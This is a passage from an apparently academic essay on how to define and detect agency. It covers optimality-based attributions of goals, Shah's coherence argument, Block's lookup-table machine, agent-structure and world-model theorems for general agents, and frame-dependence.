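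The recipe works for any deterministic policy, because an observer can replace the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 with the outputs in that policy's table. It fails for policies that involve chance, which are mixtures of other policies. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether its first output is 0 or 1, and always outputs 0 after that. If starting with 0 succeeds with probability 0.8 and starting with 1 succeeds with probability 0.6, the robot succeeds with probability 0.7, so always starting with 0 is better. If both starts succeed with probability 0.7, all three policies are equally good. Tossing the coin is not uniquely optimal in either case.

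Deterministic behavior is a poor mark of agency. A skilled player of rock, paper, scissors may choose at random so that nobody can predict her. Unlike the robot's policy, hers is not singled out by any teleo-environment.

### The argument and its weak premise

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a kind of "no-go theorem". One might have expected agents to respond in some special way that an observer could test for, and the theorem suggests that being optimal for some goal is not special at all. They see this as a challenge for methods like the one Orseau and colleagues use to tell agents from devices. The argument can be set out in four steps:

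1. Responses can reveal that a system is an agent only by being the best responses for some goal and some set of beliefs.
2. Every system's responses are the best ones for some goal and beliefs. If the system is deterministic, there are even a goal and beliefs for which no other responses are as good.
3. Some deterministic systems, such as the robot, are not agents.
4. Therefore, responses cannot separate agents from non-agents.

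The second premise is a theorem, and few people would deny the third. The first is doubtful, because an observer can ask more about a policy than whether it is optimal for some goal, such as how simple the goal is or whether the beliefs are true. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot yet rank attributions by such criteria. They suspect that it would rarely be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does.

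The argument therefore refutes the definition of an agent as a system that behaves optimally for some goal or other. A definition that adds a further requirement may still hold, depending on what the requirement excludes.

### Shah's version

Rohin Shah had earlier used a similar argument against a common line of thought in AI safety. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She would pay a little for each swap and could end up with her original drink and less money. *Coherence arguments* use cases like this to show that a sensible agent should act as though it gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and maximised the average utility it expected. The worry is that a very capable AI system would therefore have to maximise some utility, and so would pursue a goal that might conflict with ours. According to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent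 concept* (2019), Shah was criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's reply in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that behaviour can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the first premise with a creature that only twitches. An observer can define a utility function that gives one point for each twitch the creature would make given the history so far, and nothing for any other movement. The creature's behaviour then maximises that function.

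Shah's construction is simpler than McGregor and colleagues' because it needs no beliefs, and his conclusion is more modest. He leaves open that AI systems may pursue goals, but he thinks anyone who expects this needs a reason beyond the mathematics of utility, such as how developers train them. Training that rewards results would tend to eliminate a system that spent its time twitching.

According to the comment, Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Shah is also broadly correct according to the 2019 post, though the issue is more complicated than he suggests. Its author later added that the two definitions it relied on might not be useful. The twitching creature's utility function is clearly a cheat, but it is harder to state a rule that excludes it and keeps the goals of real agents.

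### Restricting goals and beliefs

The robot's goal seems artificial because it concerns the robot's own outputs. If only goals about the rest of the world were allowed, an observer could still explain the outputs by combining an ordinary goal with strange beliefs. For example, the observer could say that the robot wants a lamp in the next room to come on at least once, and believes that each output continuing the sequence gives the lamp an even chance of coming on.

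One could instead restrict the beliefs by assuming that the system knows what its outputs do. Researchers usually make a similar assumption in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer a system's rewards from its behavior in a known environment. This does not exclude the robot either, because a system that knew everything about the world might still want to output 0, 1, 0, 1.

The two restrictions do exclude it when they are combined. Suppose the robot's outputs have no effect on the lamp. The table shows whether an observer can still find a goal and beliefs for which the robot's policy is the only optimal one:

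| | Any goal | Only goals about the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| **Any beliefs** | Yes: it wants to output the sequence | Yes: it believes the sequence lights the lamp |
| **Only true beliefs** | Yes: it wants to output the sequence | No: all policies are equally good |

MacDermott and colleagues combine similar restrictions in their measure, which excludes goals about a system's own outputs and compares policies in a known environment. This is a good way to avoid trivial goals, but each restriction also excludes some real agents.

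A drummer may have promised to alternate left and right strokes whatever the audience shouts. Her goal is about her own outputs, and her responses match the robot's. A rule that excludes goals about a system's own outputs would exclude hers too.

Assuming that an agent's beliefs are true causes problems whenever the agent is mistaken. Mr Jones, for instance, doesn't know that his new grass needs less water. An observer who assumed that he knew would wrongly conclude that he didn't care about the grass, or that he enjoyed watering for its own sake. McGregor and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the true environment out of their framework, but this omission also allows the robot to have such convenient beliefs.

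Even together, the two restrictions usually leave more than one possible goal. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want to eat it or only to be near the smell. An experimenter could seal the cheese in a jar and put its smell somewhere else, but other goals would still fit both experiments. McGregor and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning is well known for this ambiguity.

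### Preferring simple goals

Another reply is to allow all goals and beliefs but give more weight to simple ones. This works well for a complicated system with a simple goal, such as AlphaGo.

The robot is harder to exclude this way, because the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 is very simple. An observer could compare the goal with a plain rule, as Orseau and colleagues do. "It alternates 0 and 1" is shorter than "it wants to alternate 0 and 1", so the robot is better described as a device, which seems right.

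But the difference in length is small, however complicated the device is. The recipe turns any deterministic rule into a goal by adding fixed instructions that give a chance of success after each output that follows the rule, and none after the first that doesn't. A fixed planning program also turns any goal into a rule, so a device's shortest goal description and shortest rule description never differ in length by more than a fixed amount, unless the observer penalises slow programs.

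A related problem arises even when everyone agrees that a system is an agent. Predicting what it will do requires knowing both its goal and its *planner*, the way it gets from a goal to an action. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that simplicity alone does not select the right pair of goal and planner.

The plumber illustrates the difficulty. She plugs an ordinary pipe but kicks a soft lead one, in each case choosing the action most likely to stop the water. At least three pairs fit her choices:

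| Goal | Planner | Ordinary pipe | Lead pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the water | Take the action most likely to achieve the goal | Plug | Kick |
| Keep the water running | Take the action least likely to achieve the goal | Plug | Kick |
| None | Follow a stored rule for each pipe | Plug | Kick |

Testing her on more pipes will not help, because all three pairs give the same response to every pipe. Choosing the simplest description does not help much either, because the first two differ by only a few words, and the stored rule can be short if it is a program instead of a long list.

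People's mistakes make it harder to infer their goals from their responses. A man says he wants to lose weight but orders dessert every evening. He may want the dessert more than he admits, or he may want to lose weight and be bad at resisting dessert. An observer can describe what he orders without deciding which is true, but must decide in order to describe his goal and his planner, the process that turns the goal into choices. The correct account of his goal and planner may therefore be longer than a description of his behaviour alone, and if it is, an observer who always preferred the shortest account would miss it.

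An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance rules out the second pair by assuming that the plumber is rational. This is sensible, since a creature that always chose the worst means to its ends would be very strange. But it is an assumption about planners that no response could confirm.

The difficulty affects goals more than agency. Someone who accepts either of the first two pairs will agree that the plumber reliably acts in ways that stop the water, and will disagree only about whether she wants it to stop. The third pair is a greater threat to the claim that she is an agent, because it describes her as a device.

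### Allowing for limited abilities

Real agents forget things and have limited time to think, so it may be unfair to compare them with every possible policy. McGregor and colleagues also consider policies that are optimal only among those with some constraint, such as limited memory. They suspect such constraints may help explain why some attributions are more natural than others, though they have only begun to study this.

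Their main example is a version of a well-known problem about an absent-minded driver. The driver is on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits and wants to leave at the second. She has no memory, so she never knows whether she has already passed an exit. If she always continues, she never leaves. If she always exits, she leaves too early. Her best policy is to choose at random. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she succeeds by continuing once and then exiting, which has probability

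p × (1 − p)

The probability of success is greatest when p is one half, where it is 1/4. For drivers without memory, tossing a fair coin is therefore the only optimal policy. Allowing for limits such as a lack of memory makes room for agents that act at random, which the original theorem excluded.

However, limiting the rival policies does not exclude the robot. Its policy beats all others for some goal, so it also beats those in any smaller group. Very strict limits make the problem worse. If a rock in a bowl can only roll to the bottom, rolling there is the best it can do for every goal.

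To exclude trivial attributions, the limits would have to apply to goals and beliefs as well as policies. For example, an observer might refuse to attribute an elaborate picture of the world to a device with very little memory. This would rule out many strange attributions, but not the robot's supposed beliefs, which are hardly more elaborate than the robot itself.

The framework also doesn't fully account for agents with limited abilities. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the world, so a teleo-environment cannot distinguish them. But a person may answer a question about the first immediately and hesitate or make a mistake on the second. McGregor and colleagues think that accounting for such delays and errors would require much more mathematics.

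### Requiring beliefs to update consistently

One could require that the beliefs attributed to a system at each moment follow from its earlier beliefs and what it has sensed since. The aim would be to stop an observer from inventing new beliefs after every trial, as with the lectern in the corridor.

McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always meet this requirement for a system without limits. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of the policy will be optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment, whatever the system senses next. The update follows Bayes' rule, but unusually, the system must act as though it has not yet succeeded.

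The castaway shows why. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a ship found his first bottle. If one did, the current runs east, and a ship will find a second bottle only if he throws it from the east beach. If none did, the current runs west, and a ship will find the second bottle only if he throws it from the west beach. Using the east beach gives him a 90 per cent chance that at least one bottle is found, while using the west beach guarantees it. He should therefore use the west beach, even though he is fairly confident that the current runs east, because the second bottle matters only if no ship found the first.

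The requirement can fail for a system with limits. Once the absent-minded driver has passed the first exit, her updated task is to take the next one, and tossing a coin is no longer a good way to do this. She still tosses it because she can't remember passing the first exit. The updated attribution is therefore not permissible, even though the original was.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply a stricter requirement to the states inside a machine. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which rewards depend on a hidden state of the world and on what the system does. The system's inputs provide only indirect evidence about the hidden state. Biehl and Virgo count a machine as an agent, relative to such a task, if an observer can match each of its internal states with a belief about the hidden state and two conditions hold:

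- Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- In every internal state, the machine's output is the best one for the matching belief.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine changes its output when this number falls below 0.1188.

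Suppose a simpler machine has to name the device in the sealed box from the transducer example. The device is equally likely to be A, which answers yes 90 per cent of the time, or B, which answers yes 10 per cent of the time. The machine's internal state is a counter that starts at 0, rises by 1 after each yes and falls by 1 after each no. The machine names A if the counter is at 0 or above, and B otherwise.

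By Bayes' rule, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of device A by nine, and each no divides them by nine. An observer can therefore match a count of 1 with odds of 9 to 1, a count of 2 with 81 to 1, and so on. The counter always moves to the number that matches the correct new odds, and the machine always names a device that is at least as likely as the other. Both conditions hold if the machine's goal is to name the right device.

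If the counter cannot go above 3, it stays there after a fourth yes, although the odds should rise from 729 to 1 to 6,561 to 1. This interpretation therefore fails, even though the machine will usually name the right device. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition covers only exact Bayesian updating. This is a serious limitation, because few animals or machines are likely to update exactly.

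The definition still counts the robot that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 as an agent. Suppose it alternates between two internal states, one for each output. An observer can say that it believes in a hidden clock that alternates between 0 and 1, and that it wants its outputs to match the clock. The belief changes exactly as it should, and the output is always the best one. The clock need not exist, because Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct.

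An observer can consistently attribute beliefs and a goal to any deterministic machine. The observer supposes that the machine believes the hidden part of the world works just like the machine's own internals, and that it wants to give the output that corresponds to the current hidden state. Consistency alone therefore cannot distinguish agents from other deterministic machines.

Knowing a machine's internal states and how inputs change them makes particular interpretations easier to refute. For example, a single fourth yes is enough to refute the claim that the machine with the limited counter tracks the odds correctly. An observer who saw only the outputs would have to wait for a longer sequence, such as five yeses followed by four noes. The odds then favour device A by 9 to 1, but the counter has fallen from 3 to −1, so the machine names device B. Internal states and their responses to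 inputs are usually much harder to discover in an animal or a trained neural network than in a counter.

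## Same responses, different insides

A chess program that works out its moves could have the same policy as a lookup table that stores them. If agency depends only on responses, then either both are agents or neither is. The philosopher Ned Block argued against a similar view of intelligence, and his argument may also apply to agency.

### Improving the Turing test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asks whether behaviour alone could make something intelligent, by which he means able to think or reason at all. He begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

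Block thinks this is a poor definition of intelligence, partly because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words like "father" and answering with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges may also be unfair to an intelligent machine with an unusual style. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes that somebody can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence.

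A machine might do well in a conversation only because nobody said anything difficult, so Block requires sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This is like judging a policy instead of a trajectory. He requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, because an intelligent person might be paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

Under the improved definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything said to it. The usual objections to behaviourism do not work against this definition. One of them is that an actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend to be intelligent this thoroughly without being intelligent.

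### A machine that looks up its replies

Block then describes a machine that seems to do that. A large team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which the second party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The list is finite because people can type only a limited number of characters in an hour.

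When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over. A smaller version stores only one reply to each possible series of remarks, so it is a lookup table.

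The machine always has a sensible reply ready, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, everything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore, intelligence is not that capacity.
5. A system that really thinks could have the same capacity and give the same replies.
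6. Therefore, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

Block's argument depends mainly on the claim that the machine is not intelligent. He supports it with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so seems to be a genius. People who discover his method stop thinking that his games show any talent, so they evidently judge talent by more than the moves.

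Block thinks a being can be intelligent without working the way humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is very different from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out intelligence only in systems that produce their behaviour in certain ways, such as by looking up responses.

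*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a behaviourist could agree that the machine doesn't think. This is plausible for a machine that only types, since it could not tell whether somebody had switched off the lights. But Block extends the example to a robot. If its senses have limited resolution, it can receive only finitely many sequences of inputs in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each. A behaviourist would then have to find something wrong with the behaviour of a robot that acts sensibly in every situation.

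### The size of the table

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table. If a person could choose from only 100 remarks at each of 20 turns, there would be 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ sequences, each needing its own entry. If every entry took one carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200 billion tonnes. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to finish.

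Block's own estimate is far larger. He supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The economical version needs entries only for the other person's 50 sentences, which still gives 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block replies that the machine only has to be possible in principle. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so one possible case of the capacity without intelligence is enough to refute it. Similarly, someone can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive, even if they don't have a better definition.

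The definition could instead require a system to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block reports that Dennett favoured this version. Block answers that it already restricts how the system works inside, which is what Block set out to show. He seems right, and favouring this version is a significant concession from Dennett, who usually judges systems by how well others can predict them.

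The objection is stronger if we treat good responses as evidence of intelligence. Since no full table can exist, anything that replies sensibly throughout a long, unpredictable conversation must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up complete histories.

### Whoever filled the table

Another reply is that the intelligence lies in whatever filled the table. Block agrees that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but he denies that this makes the machine intelligent. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, but a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would come up with its own puns.

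The machine also differs from a two-way radio, where someone at the other end hears each question and answers it. The programmers never hear the questions, so the machine itself has the capacity to respond, even though other people did the thinking.

Block adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, in which case nobody would have thought of the replies. Even if each of 10⁴⁰ entries had a 1 per cent chance of being sensible, the chance that all of them were would be only 1 in 10 to the power of 2 × 10⁴⁰. Anyone who found a working table could therefore be sure that something intelligent had helped to make it. This supports using responses as evidence of intelligence somewhere, but it does not support the definition, which says that the system giving the responses is intelligent.

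### A plumber that runs on a table

Block's conclusion is about thought and does not automatically apply to agency. Suppose a robot plumber has a table that stores a movement for every sequence of things it could sense on a job. The robot copes with wider pipes and missing plugs as well as the human plumber does. It would pass the Intentional Agency Experiment, because hearing that the plug will fail is another input that the table covers. It could even respond to changes in the effects of its actions. If the water rises whenever it turns a valve to the right, the next movement in the table can be a turn to the left.

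It is more obvious that this robot doesn't think than that it isn't an agent. A householder who wanted to keep the water running would have to hide the pipe from the robot, just as they would from a human plumber. Kenton and colleagues would probably treat the table like any frozen policy and say that the robot is an agent only together with the process that filled the table. But they would say the same of a frozen policy that calculated its movements, so their reason has nothing to do with the robot looking its movements up.

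Someone who defines agency by responses can therefore accept that the robot is an agent but insist that thinking is something else. This position is consistent, but it means that calling something an agent does not explain why its many responses all serve the same end.

### From behaviour to structure

AI safety researchers have asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, Scott Garrabrant wrote about it in 2019, and it became better known after John Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

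Garrabrant did not consider a giant lookup table an immediate counterexample to the conjecture, because finding a good one might take an agent-like search. His longer version of the conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to somebody's attention. The last possibility covers a simple program that prints every possible table, because somebody would still have to find the very good table among the others.

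*Agent structure problem* is a later attempt to make the question more precise. It takes an agent-like structure to have three parts: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing between those results. Its thought experiment runs every policy in a wide range of environments and discards those that perform badly. The question is whether the remaining policies must have this structure.

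The range of environments matters because a crude rule can work well in similar ones. If all the environments are mazes without loops, for example, a policy of following the left-hand wall always reaches the end. But a wider range does not rule out lookup tables, so the researchers also limit the length of a policy's description. A table like the one for the lamp and button roughly doubles in length with each extra step. With one bit per row, a million bytes can hold a table for 21 steps, but a table for 50 steps would have more than two quadrillion rows. A planning program can stay the same length however long it runs.

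They hope to show that any policy below a given length that performs nearly ideally over a long enough time must have at least a certain degree of agent structure. They have not proved this, and they do not yet call it a conjecture because they have not defined degrees of structure. They would find a disproof just as interesting.

The limit on length excludes tables well, but it does not exclude everything that worries Block. He also imagines a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and uses the result to control a robot. The calculation needs a very long description of the body, but that description does not grow as the conversation gets longer. Block says the computer is arguably not thinking, though he admits his argument for this is incomplete. Someone looking for agent structure might reasonably disagree with him about agency,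 since a simulation of a plumber would include whatever in her brain does the planning.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Mathematicians have made more progress on one of the three parts, the model of the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, with a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. An experimenter can change any variable in the environment, for example by fixing or reversing its value, and can choose at random between several such changes. The agent knows what the experimenter is doing but gets no practice in the changed environment.

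Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. A simplified version shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose the doctor has to say whether a patient has an infection, and all correct answers are worth the same. Before she answers, the experimenter cures each patient with probability m and tells her what m is. If a share p of the patients had the infection at first, the share that still has it is

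(1 − m) × p

An ideal doctor says yes as long as (1 − m) × p is above one half. If she switches to no when m reaches 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p must be 0.8. The experimenter has learned from her answers alone that 80 per cent of the patients were infected.

The doctor's decisions can also reveal whether infections cause fevers or fevers cause infections. Suppose a drug has brought every patient's temperature down to normal. If infections cause fevers, the infections are still there, so she should ignore the temperatures. If fevers cause infections, the drug has prevented some infections, so she should more often say no. Records of untreated patients could look the same in both cases, but her best responses to the drug would differ.

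Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, if an agent responds optimally to all such changes, an experimenter can recover the causal model of everything in the environment that affects the agent's payoff. If the agent falls short of the best average payoff by up to δ, the experimenter can still recover an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, though the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to respond well to the changes.

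The theorem has demanding assumptions. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it doesn't observe, which no real doctor could do. The agent's decision also must not alter the parts of the environment that affect its payoff. This excludes the plumber, whose work changes whether the water runs. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this last assumption, which they made mainly to simplify the proofs.

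### Recovering a model from a choice of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem about agents whose actions do change their environment. The experimenter varies the agent's goal instead of the environment. The goal is one of the agent's inputs, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it from behaviour.

A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. It can also offer a choice between several sequences. The theorem makes these assumptions:

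- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

An experimenter can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

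√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The mouse on the ice can illustrate the method, if we suppose that it understands instructions and can always return to the middle square. When it chooses to go right, it ends up on the right with probability 0.75. To discover this number, the experimenter has the mouse make one move that does not count and then choose right from the middle square ten times. The mouse succeeds in either of two ways:

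- Its first move is to the left, and it then ends up on the right at most r times out of ten.
- Its first move is to the right, and it then ends up on the right more than r times out of ten.

The first move is in effect a bet on whether the mouse will end up on the right at most r times. If r is 7, the chance of this is 0.47, so an ideal mouse bets against it by starting to the right. If r is 8, the chance is 0.76, so the mouse starts to the left. An ideal mouse would switch between r = 7 and r = 8 only if P were between about 0.74 and 0.84. More tries would narrow this range.

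The next table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.75. It shows that even an agent that often fails reveals a fairly accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

| Depth of goals (n) | Ideal agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 151 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,501 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For rare events, however, the error can be several times P. If P is 0.001, the largest error for an ideal agent at a depth of 151 is about 0.004. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned much about rare events.

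Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

By contrast, agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. To reach the right-hand square on its next move, a mouse only has to know which action is more likely to take it there. Its best choice is the same whether the chances are 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an experimenter can't use such an agent's policy to put any useful limits on the probabilities, even if the agent always makes the best choice.

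*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole environment, as long as δ is below one half. It also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. For example, an experimenter could ask the mouse either to end up on the right several times in a row or to slip once. An ideal mouse prefers four successes in a row (probability 0.32) to one slip (0.25), and one slip to five successes in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place P between about 0.72 and 0.76.

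### A model inside, or only information

Whether these theorems answer Block by showing that the right responses require the right insides depends on what it means to have a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is any sufficiently accurate approximation of the environment's probabilities, and an agent has one if somebody can calculate it from the agent's policy. They accept that the agent may not use it to plan.

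A lookup table can have a world model in this sense. Suppose a device stores only the mouse's first move for each value of r from 0 to 10, with "right" for 0 to 7 and "left" for 8 to 10. A reader can work out from these entries that P is between about 0.74 and 0.84. But the device has no entry for P and can't use the estimate for anything else, such as choosing between one slip and five successes in a row.

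The theorems therefore show that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the system contains a separate model that it consults. Somebody or something had to obtain that information before the table could be right, so the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, seems more accurate than the claim that such agents "contain" world models.

The result is still much stronger than the *good regulator theorem* of 1970. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random, although people often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. A controller that doesn't act at random might do the same thing in every state, whereas a mouse that always started to the right, whatever r was, would lose many of its bets.

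Cifuentes's proof shows how little may be happening inside an agent. When the agent can't see the whole environment, one of the best policies is to reason only about the first move, placing the right bet, and then move at random until the sub-goals have come up often enough. This works because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

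*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent must have a predictive internal state if it does well on average at certain prediction tasks. The machine with the limited counter, for example, sometimes names the less likely device because it can't distinguish three yeses from five. To do better, it would need a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

This does establish something about the inside of a system, but Block's machine also meets the requirement. The machine has to keep track of everything both parties have said to find its next reply, so its memory is in a different state for each possible conversation.

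The strongest case for an internal model combines these results with a limit on the system's size. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so a table that stored a move for every goal would soon be impossibly large. A compact system that did well at all of them would have to derive many answers from the same stored information. That information would plausibly work much like a model, though none of these theorems proves it.

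### Agents that consider their own options

An opposing view makes the inner model part of the definition. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. Davoody Beni draws on computational neuroscience and intends the definition to cover natural and artificial agents.

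Davoody Beni's view and the proposal to define agency by responses both involve counterfactuals, but they differ in who considers them. On the response-based proposal, an observer asks what the plumber would do if the pipe were wider. On Davoody Beni's view, the plumber herself must be able to consider what would happen if she used the rag instead of the plug. An observer can study what an automatic door would do in many different situations, though the door presumably doesn't consider any counterfactuals itself.

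Davoody Beni calls this ability "super-explanatory", meaning that it accounts for many of the other features that agents share. If the plumber compares the likely results of her options, that one fact explains why she chooses a larger plug for a wide pipe and a kick for a soft lead one. It also gives us a reason to expect sensible behaviour in new situations, as long as her model is accurate there. Shah found that the intentional stance lacks such a reason.

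This definition may exclude some systems that respond flexibly. The lever device and the wasp that adjusts its food deliveries, for example, may not consider any alternatives. People who regard them as simple agents will think the definition too narrow. The plumber qualifies even when she works out of habit, because the definition requires only the ability to model outcomes.

The definition also makes agency harder to establish from outside. Two robot plumbers could respond identically to every situation but work differently inside. One stores the correct movement for each situation. The other stores the chance that each possible movement will stop the water, and picks the movement with the highest chance. Both look things up, but only the second has anything like a model of its options. An engineer could tell them apart by opening them and trying to change one of these chances, which only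 the second robot stores. If it gives the plug a chance of 0.9 and the rag 0.6, lowering the plug's chance to 0.1 will make it choose the rag.

Richens and Everitt describe a similar test on a neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity and altered it. The network's predictions changed as though the pieces had moved, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is good evidence that the network uses a model of the board. But the network had learned only to predict legal moves, so the experiment does not show that it was comparing ways to win.

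## Which inputs to vary, and where the system ends

To apply a definition of agency based on responses to inputs, an observer must first choose where the system ends. Suppose an engineer changes a number stored inside a robot plumber. This changes the system itself if the system is the whole robot, but if the system is only the part that picks the robot's movements, the number comes from outside it, and changing the number tests how the system responds to an input. The observer must also decide which inputs count and, since nobody can try them all, which ones to test.

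### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without making several choices of this kind. They call the whole set of choices a reference frame, or *frame* for short. They describe agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they use four conditions that come largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors:

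- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
- The system is the source of its own actions.
- It has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its surroundings.
- It steers what happens to it in the light of those goals.

Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice. They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. An observer might count the stick as part of the person or not, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.

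One example contrasts a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The wall's fall originates in the ball and its operator, while the flapping originates in the bird. In a causal model, however, the source of an action depends on which variables the observer has included.

McGregor and colleagues proved that every policy fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. To apply the condition about goals, an observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Dennett's, for example, is to ask whether the goal is useful for prediction.

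The last condition is ambiguous in the same way as the example of the device that pulls levers. The device adapts if any suitable change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change.

Abel and colleagues use a working thermostat to illustrate their conclusion. They point out that an observer could draw its boundary in several ways and could also describe its goal differently. Here is one way to fill in two frames for Bennett's thermostat:

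| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The switch and the heater | The switch alone |
| Source of action | The heat comes from inside the boundary | The room's temperature moves the switch |
| Goal | A goal counts if it predicts the outputs | A goal counts only if it predicts them better than a short rule |
| Adaptation | Any suitable change of output counts | Only a change in the switching rule counts |
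| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

This is a convincing argument that we need a frame to judge whether a system is an agent. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, a stronger claim that doesn't follow. If two people disagree about whether a change in output counts as adaptation, they are using different definitions of an agent, and one definition may be better than the other for a given purpose.

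Choosing a boundary is different, because it determines which object the question is about. The switch and heater together can be an agent even if the switch alone is not, just as a car can weigh more than its engine. Including the process that created the thermostat, as Kenton and colleagues do, also changes the object. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case rests on all four conditions. They present the case as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

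### One thermometer in three models

Even when everyone accepts the same definition, what counts as an agent still depends partly on the frame. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms can classify the same variable as a decision, a utility or neither, depending on what else the model includes. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct.

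| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

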